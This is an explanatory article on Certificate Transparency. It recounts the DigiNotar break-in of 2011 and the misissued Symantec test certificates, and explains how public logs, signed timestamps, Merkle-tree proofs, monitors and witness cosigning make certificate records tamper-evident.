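# Certificate Transparency and Independent Witnessing as a Model for AI Incident Records

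## Website certificates and the DigiNotar break-in of 2011

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A log's operator can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection. Browser makers came to require logging after an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, in the summer of 2011 and produced hundreds of false ones. In a later addition called witness cosigning, outside parties check that a log has only grown and then sign its current state, so that its operator cannot show different histories to different people. Researchers have since proposed similar arrangements for records about AI systems and the computing power behind them.

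### How a browser checks a website

Website certificates use public-key cryptography. A site's operator generates two matching keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The operator can sign a file with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that signature but not to produce one.

Signing depends on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches the first. Anyone who holds the hash of a file can therefore check later whether a copy is the same. (A Merkle tree, the structure inside a Certificate Transparency log, does this for a whole list of entries at once.)

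*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report on the DigiNotar break-in that the Dutch security company Fox-IT wrote for the Dutch interior ministry, illustrates a limit of checking files by their hashes. Five program files on one of DigiNotar's servers had creation dates from a night when the intruder was active. The server used these files to reach the device that held the company's signing keys, so a modified version would have been serious. The manufacturer sent the hashes of its original files, and they matched those of the files on the server. The investigators concluded that the files were genuine, but added that the intruder might have installed modified versions for a while and then restored the originals, which a later hash comparison could not detect.

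To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and applies the private key to the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this content, but not that the content is true or that the person had any right to use the key.

A browser connecting to a website for the first time needs a way to tell which public key belongs to it. A certificate is a signed file stating that a given public key belongs to a given website or address. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file, and is supposed to check before signing that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the CAs they accept, called the root store. A CA typically uses its main key, the root, to sign an intermediate key, which it then uses to sign website certificates. The browser follows these signatures back until it reaches a root on its list.

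Each certificate also carries a serial number. To withdraw a certificate, a CA marks that number as revoked. A browser can send the number to the CA's status server to check whether the certificate is still good.

The weak point is the root store, the list of CAs that a browser trusts. In 2011 a browser accepted certificates from about 600 CAs, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and any of them could issue a certificate for any site. Choosing its own CA carefully did not protect Google, because a CA it had never dealt with could sign a certificate for google.com that browsers would accept as equally good. ENISA concluded that all secure websites were only as secure as the weakest CA on the list. It also pointed out that users could not move to a better CA, which left websites with little reason to pay for one.

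### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued ordinary website certificates, certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and certificates for government services such as vehicle and real-estate registration. The common browsers and operating systems included its root certificate in their trust stores.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues date the first intrusion to 17 June 2011. Two of DigiNotar's public web servers ran an outdated version of a web publishing program with known security holes, and the intruder used them to get from the internet into the company's internal network. From there the intruder reached a database server in the office network, probably with a password stored in a configuration file on one of the web servers. The intruder then used custom-built tools to pass remote-desktop sessions through the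 firewall, disguised as ordinary secure web traffic. On 1 July the intruder was inside the innermost network segment, which held the CA servers. The investigators never established how the intruder got there, because they did not examine the workstation on which the first suspicious activity appeared.

The CA servers had strong physical protection, in a room with a hand scanner and interlocking doors, but they were much more exposed on the network. Prins (2011) explained in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, the interim report of 5 September, that all of them belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's name and password gave access to every server. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force. *Black Tulip* counts all eight CA servers as compromised, although its list of machines on which investigators found the intruder's traces names six of them.

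DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the keys. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. But several CAs at DigiNotar automatically signed and published lists of revoked certificates, so their keys were always active. An intruder who controlled the server could get genuine signatures from the module with those keys.

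The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and first succeeded at 13:05 on 10 July, with a certificate for every address under google.com. By midnight the intruder had made 283 certificates on two servers. Another 124 followed on 18 July, and duplicates of those 124 on 20 July. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, under names that included Skype, Facebook, the CIA and the Israeli and British foreign intelligence services. They called the list non-exhaustive because they could recognise a rogue certificate only by its implausible name, and would have missed one in the name of an ordinary Dutch business.

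### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had a routine test that compared newly issued certificates with the customer records in its back office, but the test had been out of order. When staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that matched no customer, and DigiNotar revoked 128 of them at once. It found 129 more the next day and another 75 by 27 July, according to Prins. The total, 332, equals the number of rogue certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the databases with their serial numbers. DigiNotar had therefore found the rogue certificates still in its databases, but not the Google certificate that did the damage.

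At the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had the matter under control, although it had learned on 28 July that someone at an Iranian IP address had checked the status of one of the rogue certificates. It told neither the public nor the browser makers. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up*, which explains why Firefox dropped the company, lists the failure to notify first among its reasons and notes that some of the certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. As the news broke, Kathleen Wilson, who was responsible for Mozilla's root store, wrote on a Mozilla mailing list that to her knowledge the CA had never made contact. Peter Gutmann replied that he and others had already called for compulsory breach notification (Wilson and Gutmann, 2011).

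Large-scale use of the Google certificate began on 4 August, sixteen days after DigiNotar's discovery. Someone was diverting Iranian users of Google to a machine that presented the rogue certificate, which is known as a man-in-the-middle attack. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that the attacker had most likely fed false entries to the servers that translate website names into network addresses. These servers store the answers only for a limited time, which would fit the sudden rises and falls in the traffic. The attacker could read mail and steal login cookies, then reset victims' passwords on other services that sent reset links to Gmail.

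It ended by luck. On 28 August a Gmail user, a customer of the Iranian provider ParsOnline, posted a warning from his browser on a Google support forum. He was using Google's Chrome, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites and had blocked the page. Others posted similar reports. Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August.

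DigiNotar then searched its management software for the serial number of the posted certificate and did not find it, so to revoke the certificate it had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one. The revocation took effect at 7:09 that evening, 41 days after the routine test had first shown that something was wrong. Even then DigiNotar played the matter down. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, the company first implied a smaller number of false certificates and a spokesperson then conceded "several dozen", although it had already revoked more than 300.

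Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores over the following days. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory of 6 September that removal alone was not enough, because if another CA had also signed DigiNotar's certificates, a browser could still trace them to a root it accepted. Mozilla therefore explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediate certificates. The Dutch state took over management of the company on 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

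Mozilla then asked every CA in its programme to audit its own systems, as eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach* (2011) reported. There was reason to doubt that audits would be enough, since DigiNotar had passed an independent audit against the European standard for CAs every year, as ENISA noted. ENISA also raised the question of size. Comodo, a CA with roughly a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and removing it would have cut off so many websites that it could be called too large to fail.

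### What the records could prove

Removing a whole CA is a drastic remedy for 531 bad certificates. The reason for it lay in the state of DigiNotar's records.

DigiNotar's CA software logged each signing request only on the server that did the signing. The intruder had full administrative rights on these servers, and the investigators found that someone had deleted or manipulated database records on them. A suspicious log entry was therefore some evidence of a rogue certificate, but a log without such entries didn't show that no rogue certificates had been issued, because the intruder could have deleted the entries. Hoogstraaten and colleagues repeat this caution in nearly every chapter that discusses the CA servers.

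The software signed blocks of log entries, and a DigiNotar employee ran the signature check on all the log files. Two files failed, both from the server that had issued most of the rogue certificates. The others passed, but passing did not prove that a log was complete. On the server that issued government certificates, someone, presumably the intruder, switched off the logging service at 2:13 a.m. on 2 July, and it stayed off for eight hours. The remaining entries were intact and properly signed, with a gap between them. The investigators also described how an intruder could avoid leaving a gap, by copying the databases and logs, issuing certificates, and then restoring the copies. The restored log would be an authentic earlier version, so its signatures should verify.

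The handling of DigiNotar's government certificates shows how a clean log can give false reassurance. The Dutch government's emergency response team first judged these certificates unaffected, and Mozilla exempted them at the government's request when it stopped trusting DigiNotar. The government withdrew its assessment within days, after an audit, according to a Mozilla statement preserved on Launchpad, a software development site. Prins wrote in the interim report that the log files on the server that issued the government certificates were valid and showed no deletions. Yet his team had found traces on that server of an intruder with administrator rights, along with two serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

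Investigators found mismatches throughout DigiNotar's records. For 198 of the rogue certificates, they had a log entry but no certificate. The log recorded the name on each certificate but not the serial number needed for revocation, so DigiNotar could not revoke these certificates. The databases also contained 236 serial numbers with no matching certificate, and the investigators could not tell how many were rogue and how many were left over from software errors or abandoned requests. From 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar made its status server report every serial number outside the company's own records as revoked. Until then, the server had accepted unknown serial numbers, as the standard prescribed.

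The certificates that DigiNotar did know about were also in doubt. Its software could probably produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an existing one but a different key, so a certificate that appeared to date from long before June 2011 might be a forgery from July. The investigators therefore concluded that all certificates from the affected CAs, including legitimate ones, had become unreliable. They made one exception, for the CA that served electronic payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout and its key could not have signed anything. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had inserted or removed the other smartcards. Even a handwritten list kept away from the network might have cleared more of its CAs.

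### The records that did help

Investigators learned most from records that the intruder could not easily reach, and the richest came from the victims' own machines. When a browser in Iran received the rogue Google certificate, it could send the serial number to DigiNotar's status server for checking, and the server logged the request. Between the end of July and 29 August the server answered "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. The interim report placed more than 99 per cent of these addresses in Iran. The final report placed 95 per cent of the requests there, and a sample of the rest came mainly from proxies and exit points of anonymity networks that people in Iran may well have been using. The address count is a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never made the check.

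This log also belonged to DigiNotar, and its design made it no safer than the others. But its entries originated on several hundred thousand computers outside the company, and nearly all of them date from after 24 July, when the intruder's last known traces in the network end. The log's shortcoming was that each request carries a serial number but no name, so an unknown number shows that somebody used a certificate but not for which site. The surge for a single serial number was in the log from 4 August, more than three weeks before the forum post, but it helped no one at the time. Fox-IT later recommended that CAs search this data for unknown numbers.

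The firewall's log, kept on a separate machine, had recorded some 113 million connections over two months. The investigators could use it to date the intruder's movement between parts of the network, but it did not record traffic within any one part.

Other evidence came from a server in the United Kingdom. A tool the intruder had left at DigiNotar connected to it, and investigators received a copy of the server after an official request for assistance. Its web log showed visits from an address in Iran. The same address appears in the log of DigiNotar's own web server for a single request on 24 July, which a proxy in the Netherlands repeated five seconds later. Apparently the intruder had forgotten to use the proxy the first time. Eight status checks for a rogue Yahoo certificate also came from this address, the first less than two hours after the certificate was created. To remove the address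 from the evidence, the intruder would have had to alter logs on separate machines, one of them in another country.

### Four ways a record can fail

The DigiNotar records went wrong in four ways that recur wherever one party keeps a record that others rely on: false entries, missing entries, later alterations, and different copies for different readers.

A false entry is a statement that was untrue when made. Each rogue certificate was a false entry, because its signature was real but its claim about who owned the key, such as Google, was wrong. Cryptography cannot detect this, since it verifies only who signed. Detection requires a person who knows the facts or a second record to compare against. DigiNotar's routine test found the false certificates by comparing them with a list of actual customers. Google would have recognised the false certificate for its own name immediately, but had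 nowhere to look for one.

An entry is missing when something happened and nobody recorded it, as in the eight hours without logging on 2 July or the unrecorded use of smartcards. The eight-hour gap was visible in the log, but nobody can find a single omitted event by studying the record itself. It comes to light only when a trace elsewhere refers to it. One such trace was a status check for a serial number that DigiNotar had never listed.

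In a later alteration, somebody changes or deletes a log entry after it was recorded. This happened to the Google certificate, whose serial number survived only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT recovered. A well-executed deletion looks the same afterwards as an entry that was never made, and the investigators often could not tell which had occurred. The difference matters for prevention because an outsider holding a hash of DigiNotar's log from the evening of 10 July could have detected any later edit to those entries, but not an event that was never logged.

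The last failure, giving different copies to different readers, requires no tampering with stored files. In August 2011, a user in Tehran who asked for Google received one certificate and a user in Amsterdam received another. Both certificates passed the standard check, which gave neither user reason for suspicion. DigiNotar kept no public log, but a log's operator can deceive readers in the same way by giving an auditor one version and everyone else another, each complete and correctly signed. Detecting this requires two people to compare the copies they received. Chrome made a similar comparison when it checked the certificate from Iran against what Google had built into the browser, and the forum post then brought the Iranian copy to people who had seen only the genuine one.

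## How Certificate Transparency works

In 2011 Google had no place to look for false certificates issued in its name. Three of its engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, began building one that year. In June 2013 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released their design as an experimental standard, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described logs that anyone can read and to which CAs would submit every certificate they issue. A log cannot stop a CA from signing a false certificate, but it lets the owner of the name find out. The engineers expected browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that was not in a log, which would leave CAs little choice but to submit them.

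### From request to alert

Suppose the operator of example.org asks a CA for a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name, as CAs did in 2011. It must now also obtain signed statements from logs and put them inside the certificate. This is circular, because a log has to see the certificate before it can sign a statement about it, but the certificate is incomplete without that statement.

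The CA gets around this with a precertificate, which contains everything the final certificate will contain, including the name, public key, serial number and dates. The CA adds a marker called the "poison extension", which makes browsers reject the file so it can't be used to run a website, and then signs the result. Under RFC 6962 this signature is binding, so a false precertificate counts as a false certificate even if the CA never issues the final one.

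The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the intermediate certificates that link it to a root. Each log checks that the signatures lead to a root on its own list of accepted CAs, which keeps strangers from filling the log with junk. The log also stores the whole chain, so the CA cannot later deny responsibility for the entry. The log does not check whether the applicant had a right to the domain name.

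The log replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time and the certificate's content. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, also runs logs. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* (2026) includes a worked example that submits the certificate of Let's Encrypt's own website to one of them. The log replies with a single line of text, which encodes a time in the early hours of 11 July 2026 and the position 346,277,125 in the log.

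The CA then removes the poison marker, inserts the SCTs and signs the final certificate. A browser can remove the SCTs to recover the content that the logs signed, then check each log's signature against it. The operator of example.org installs the certificate as before and need not know that logs exist. A web server can also send SCTs separately during connection setup, but most servers do not support this. Chrome used to accept SCTs inside a response from the CA's status server too. *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting them this way from May 2026. Far fewer than one connection in ten million used the method at the time.

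An SCT is the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). The log periodically adds its new entries to a Merkle tree and signs a new checkpoint, which contains the tree's size and root.

When somebody visits example.org, Chrome first follows the certificate's signatures back to a root in its root store, as it did in 2011, and then checks the SCTs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for one valid longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators, and at least one must still be in good standing with Chrome on the day of the visit. The other SCTs can come from logs that Chrome has since retired, if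 the logs issued them before retirement. If a certificate has too few valid SCTs, the connection fails with an error.

A monitor fetches a log's latest checkpoint, verifies its signature, downloads all the entries and computes the tree itself. If the resulting root differs from the one in the checkpoint, something is wrong with the log. The monitor then searches the new entries for names on its watch list and alerts their owners. The owner of example.org knows which certificates it ordered and can ask the CA to revoke any others.

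DigiNotar's routine test also compared certificates with a list of genuine orders, but only its staff saw the result. If browsers had required SCTs in July 2011, the intruder would have had to submit the google.com certificate to logs for it to work. With a 24-hour merge delay, Google could have seen it on 11 July, more than three weeks before the large-scale attack on Iranian users began.

### A promise of inclusion and not a proof

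An SCT does not prove that the certificate is in the log. In the original design, the log signs the SCT before adding the entry, so the signature is valid even if the operator never adds the entry, whether through a fault or on purpose. The browser cannot detect the omission from the SCT alone.

Chrome examines little of the log. Its enforcement code comes from the open-source project Chromium (2014), and developers have revised it many times since. The code takes the SCTs whose signatures Chrome has already verified, discards duplicates from the same log, counts the rest and looks for two different operators. It does not request an inclusion proof. SCTs from newer logs must contain the entry's position, but Chrome checks only that a number of the right length is there. A comment in the code reads "Any value is a valid leaf index."

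Laurie and colleagues chose this arrangement for speed and reliability. If a browser had to fetch a proof before it showed a page, every visit would depend on the log's server being reachable, and firewalls would block some requests. If a CA had to wait for the log to process its entry, certificates would take longer to issue. The design therefore defers checking whether the log added the entry as promised.

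A false certificate can be in use before monitors can see it. If the log works properly, this period lasts no longer than the merge delay. If it doesn't, the rule requiring SCTs from different operators' logs gives some protection, because the certificate stays hidden only if every log that supplied an SCT fails to publish it.

### The Merkle tree

A log operator could commit to its contents by publishing a single hash of the whole list, but a reader would then have to download the entire list to check one entry. According to Aas, a single Let's Encrypt log covering certificates that expire within one half-year took up between 7 and 10 terabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the same commitment but lets a reader check an entry using only a small amount of data.

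The use of such a tree for logs predates Certificate Transparency. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach presented a "history tree" for tamper-evident logging in 2009. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles logs whose number of entries is not a power of two.

RFC 6962 uses the hash function SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long. It defines two operations, in which the sign || means that one string follows another:

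```
hash of an entry   = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
hash of a pair     = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The extra byte at the front, zero for entries and one for pairs, stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes from the tree as a logged entry. Without it, the pair would have the same hash whether it was treated as an entry or as a pair.

The standard illustrates the tree with a log of seven entries, d0 to d6. The log splits the list at the largest power of two smaller than its length, then splits each part the same way. Seven entries divide into four and three, and the three divide into two and one. The tree's shape depends only on the number of entries, so anyone who knows that number can work out the shape.

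| Hash | Computed from | Entries it covers |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e, f | one entry each | d0, d1, d2, d3, d4, d5, in that order |
| j | one entry | d6 |
| g | a and b | d0 and d1 |
| h | c and d | d2 and d3 |
| i | e and f | d4 and d5 |
| k | g and h | d0 to d3 |
| l | i and j | d4 to d6 |
| root | k and l | all seven |

If someone alters d2, its hash c changes, and so do h, k and the root. The log has already signed the old root in a checkpoint, so anyone who kept that checkpoint can see that the new tree doesn't match it.

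An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. For d0 it consists of the three hashes b, h and l. The person checking it already has the entry d0 and a signed checkpoint, and proceeds as follows:

1. Hash d0 to get a.
2. Combine a with b to get g.
3. Combine g with h to get k.
4. Combine k with l to get the root, and compare it with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two roots match, d0 is in the log. The proof does not need the other six entries, because b stands in for d1, h for the next two and l for the last three. With a sound hash function, an operator cannot feasibly fake a proof for an entry that is not in the log. The proof for d6 needs only i and k, because d6 has no neighbour at the lowest level.

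A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the checkpoint when the log had four entries and its root was k, the hash of d0 to d3. The log now has seven entries and a new root, and the proof is the single hash l. The monitor hashes the saved k together with l and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had changed or removed one of them, the left half of the new tree would no longer have the hash k, and no value of l would produce the new root.

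The proof needs more hashes when the old size is not a power of two. The proof from three entries to seven consists of c, d, g and l. The old root combines g with c, so the monitor first uses them to confirm the root it saved. It then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the new root. Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries must be the same in both trees.

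These proofs stay small because each level of the tree halves the number of remaining entries. An inclusion proof needs at most one hash per level, and a tree of n entries has log₂ n levels, rounded up. Thirty levels can hold 1,073,741,824 entries, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds one hash. A consistency proof can be one hash longer, or 992 bytes at a billion entries. The entry at position 346,277,125 in the Let's Encrypt example needed at most 29 hashes when it joined the log.

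Both proofs refer to a particular checkpoint, so they are only as trustworthy as the checkpoint the reader holds. An operator could create a split view by showing one growing tree to monitors and another to a chosen victim, and every proof would succeed within its own tree.

### Who can detect what

The submitter is usually the CA, but anyone may submit a certificate if its signatures lead to a root that the log accepts. A person who finds a suspicious certificate can therefore put it on record, much as the Iranian Gmail user did when he posted his on a forum. Submitters can see when a log refuses a certificate or doesn't respond, and they can check the signature on the SCT, but they cannot yet see whether the log will add the certificate as promised.

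Log operators can reject submissions without a valid chain of signatures, but they cannot recognise a misissued certificate, because its signatures are also valid. RFC 6962 forbids them from placing conditions on reading the log or sharing its data, so that outsiders can check for misissued certificates.

A monitor can find a misissued certificate only with help from someone who knows which certificates are genuine. It also detects when a log's entries do not produce the root hash in the log's checkpoint. It cannot see a certificate that nobody logged, or one that appears only in a version of the log it never receives.

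An auditor does not need to read the whole log. Once an SCT's merge deadline has passed, the auditor can request an inclusion proof to check that the certificate was added to the log. It can also request a consistency proof between two checkpoints to check that no earlier entries were changed or removed. It does not look for misissued certificates, and it can check only the SCTs that reach it. Browsers are the natural places to find SCTs, but a browser that asks a log about one certificate reveals to the log's operator which site its user has visited. To address this privacy problem, Laurie and colleagues suggested that browsers could request a batch of certificates from around the same time or go through a trusted auditor.

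Google does much of this auditing itself. Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, described Google's monitoring program, which tests whether logs are available, whether they include the certificates they promised to include, and whether successive trees are consistent. Google expects 99 per cent availability and no errors in a log's contents. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also asks operators to accept a special Google root named after the merge delay, presumably so that Google can submit test certificates and time how long they take to appear. These test entries reveal a slow or faulty log more readily than a log that cheats on selected certificates. To detect selective cheating, auditors need SCTs from certificates that people have encountered on the web, and Chrome collects some of these. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* describes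 this as an additional layer of security.

The browser is the enforcement point, the party that refuses to act on anything not shown to be logged. It detects a certificate without enough SCTs, an SCT with a bad signature, and an SCT from a log that the browser maker does not accept. It accepts a misissued certificate with good SCTs until somebody notices and the CA or the browser maker blocks it. Laurie and colleagues caution that a valid SCT means the owner of the name has had some time to notice a misissued certificate, but the owner may not have looked, or the CA may have refused to revoke it.

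Certificate Transparency addresses three of the four failures in DigiNotar's records. Monitors look for false entries, browsers deter missing ones by refusing certificates without evidence of logging, and auditors can expose later alterations. For the fourth, different copies shown to different readers, RFC 6962 relied on "gossip", in which a log's readers exchange checkpoints. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the log would prove misconduct to anyone. But the standard left the method of exchange to a later document, and witness cosigning is one way to fill that gap.

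### Why nearly every certificate is in a log

A CA has little reason to log its certificates voluntarily. Logging makes its mistakes public and benefits domain owners who may not be its customers. In 2011, ENISA noted a similar lack of incentive among websites choosing a CA.

Browser makers changed the incentive by refusing certificates without SCTs. If a site operator installs such a certificate, visitors see an error page and complain to the operator, who passes the complaints on to the CA. Submitting a precertificate takes the CA almost no effort by comparison, so it logs by default. Browsers can also refuse a certificate without anyone investigating who broke a rule. Google's Certificate Transparency policy expressly does not treat an unlogged certificate as misissued or as a breach of its rules for CAs, but the certificate does not work in Chrome.

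Some customers still wanted to stay out of the logs. DigiCert (2026), a large CA with no connection to DigiNotar, explained that they did not want to publish certain names, for reasons of branding, privacy or network security. With logging, a new product's web address or the name of an internal server would appear on a public list as soon as the customer obtained a certificate for it. DigiCert allowed customers to opt out, although browsers showed a warning for the resulting certificates. Most of its customers logged everything.

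Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains that the refusal applies only to CAs that a browser or device trusts by default. A CA that a company or anyone else has installed on a particular computer is exempt, and administrators can set policies that turn off the check in some cases.

A copy of Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it has not received a new list of accepted logs for 70 days. Google publishes a new list every day. Without the time limit, an old copy would block legitimate websites whose SCTs came from newer logs it did not recognise, and operators would have to wait indefinitely before anyone could rely on a new log. The drawback is that a copy cut off from updates for 70 days will accept an unlogged certificate.

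### How the requirements grew

Chrome introduced its requirement in stages, starting in 2015 with extended-validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the website. In April 2018 it extended the requirement to all newly issued public certificates. Until April 2022, one of the SCTs usually had to come from a log run by Google. Google then replaced this with the current rule requiring logs from different operators. Hardenize welcomed the change because Google's logs were no longer a single point of failure, at least in theory, but noted that the system would need more operators in practice.

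Apple adopted requirements similar to Chrome's for its devices. Mozilla took longer, and Firefox began enforcing logging on desktop computers with version 135 in February 2025, almost seven years after Chrome did so for all new certificates. Firefox for Android followed in November 2025.

Earlier rules governed which certificates a browser would accept. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) added a duty for the CAs themselves. From 15 June 2026, any CA whose certificates lead to a root in Chrome's root store must submit every precertificate for a website to at least one accepted log before issuing the certificate. Google recommends, but does not require, logging the final certificate within 24 hours. DigiCert told its customers that the rule also covered final certificates, which goes further than Google's text, and ended its logging opt-out on 1 June. It advised customers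 who needed secrecy to use a private CA that browsers don't trust by default.

A CA can meet the new duty with a single log, but a certificate with only one SCT still fails Chrome's check. The duty also covers certificates not meant for browsers, such as those for software that makes its own connections and does not look for SCTs. A CA that fails to comply must publish an incident report, and Google may remove it from the root store. Breaches are hard to discover, because a certificate that a CA has kept out of every log comes to light only if someone encounters it in use.

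### Logs as plain files

Growth in the number of certificates strained the original design. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, Aas wrote, and its cloud bill for RFC 6962 logs was approaching seven figures a year. The logs kept their entries in databases and computed a separate answer to every request for a proof. Downloading a whole log could overload the database, and when the operator limited the rate of requests to prevent this, monitors fell behind. One of Let's Encrypt's test logs failed when its database reached a limit of 16 tebibytes.

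Operators had already split their logs by certificate expiry date, so that each log covered a limited period and could close once its certificates had expired. Google requires this of new logs. Splitting made the databases smaller, but several important logs still failed to add entries within the merge delay. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses this deadline, which leaves fewer logs for everybody else.

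In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, proposed a design that became the static log. CAs submit certificates as before, and the Merkle tree is the same, but the log publishes its contents as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 neighbouring items, either certificates or hashes from one level of the tree. Readers download the tiles they need and assemble proofs themselves, so the log's server no longer computes them. A reader can compute the eight levels above a tile's 256 hashes, so four tiles of about 8 kilobytes each are enough for an inclusion proof in a log of a billion entries. The tiles contain more data than the 960-byte proof, but they never change once they are full, so any web cache can store and serve them cheaply.

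Static logs also handle the merge delay differently. They hold each submission briefly, add it to the tree along with others, and only then return the SCT, which contains the entry's position. This is why the SCT in the Let's Encrypt example includes one. Anyone with the SCT can use the position to find the right tiles and check that the certificate is there.

The SCT is still not a proof. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, set a maximum merge delay of one minute for these logs. In the replies, Luke Valenta asked why the delay was not zero, since the log has to know an entry's position before it can sign. Matthew McPherrin answered that a log could assign the position first and publish the files later.

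Chrome began to accept static logs in March 2025, on condition that every certificate also had an SCT from an RFC 6962 log. The condition protected websites in case the new software failed, and gave monitors time to add support for the new format. Without it, monitors that could read only RFC 6962 logs would have missed certificates that appeared only in static logs. In November 2025, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the condition. By then Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, and many of the major monitors had told Google that they could read them. Because of the 70-day limit and the time it takes to update browsers, CAs could not rely on the change before mid-March 2026. Chrome's current policy no longer contains the condition.

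Let's Encrypt has since closed its RFC 6962 logs and runs only static ones. Other operators may continue to run RFC 6962 logs, and Google committed to accepting new ones until at least the end of 2026.

### Cosignatures and the browsers

As of 2026, no major browser requires witness cosigning to accept a certificate. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require a minimum number of SCTs, and Chrome's enforcement code does not check for a checkpoint or an outside party's signature on one. Google's published schedule does not change this before 2027.

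Google is planning a new kind of certificate that would let browsers check for themselves that it has been logged. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break today's signatures, and the replacements are much larger, which matters because a certificate contains signatures from the CA and from each log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes Merkle Tree Certificates to reduce the number of signatures sent. A CA would keep a log of everything it issues and sign one checkpoint for what could be millions of certificates. Each website would then send browsers a short inclusion proof instead of a separate signature and a set of SCTs. A certificate of this kind could not exist outside a log.

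A CA that runs its own log could still hide its contents from monitors, or show them different ones. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, therefore expected Chrome to require two cosignatures, one from the CA and one from a mirror under separate management. Unlike a witness, a mirror keeps a full copy of the log. DeBlasio explained that a failure at one operator should not make certificates invisible to monitors, and stressed that the details were not final. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, announced a test version that has the same two-signature rule and that Chrome trusts only if a user switches it on.

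Google plans to start production use in the first quarter of 2027 with established log operators, and to admit other CAs from the third quarter. The existing root programme, with its SCTs, will continue alongside.

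## How public logs exposed Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec, an American security software company, bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also sold certificates under the names Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2015 its certificates made up more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates. ENISA had asked in 2011 whether Comodo, with a quarter of the market, was too large for browser makers to remove. Browser makers faced the same question about Symantec between 2015 and 2018, after outsiders found certificates in the logs that the company should never have issued.

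### A precertificate for google.com

On the evening of 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. Symantec explained that the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to believe that users were at risk, but Google still blocked the key in Chrome.

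The discovery depended on the certificate being an extended-validation one, because Chrome had required logging for those since January. An ordinary certificate for google.com would not have had to appear in any log. Logs run by Google and by DigiCert both contained copies of the precertificate, so the evidence did not rest on Google's records alone.

Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) claimed that the company itself "first discovered" the problem on 18 September. Eighteen months later, in answers to Mozilla, Symantec gave the date as 16 September and added "Externally reported".

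Symantec at first disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the knowledge of the domains' owners, five organisations that included Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's engineers found several more after searching the logs for a few minutes (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). On 6 October they sent the results to the other root store operators, who could check them independently. Symantec audited itself again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

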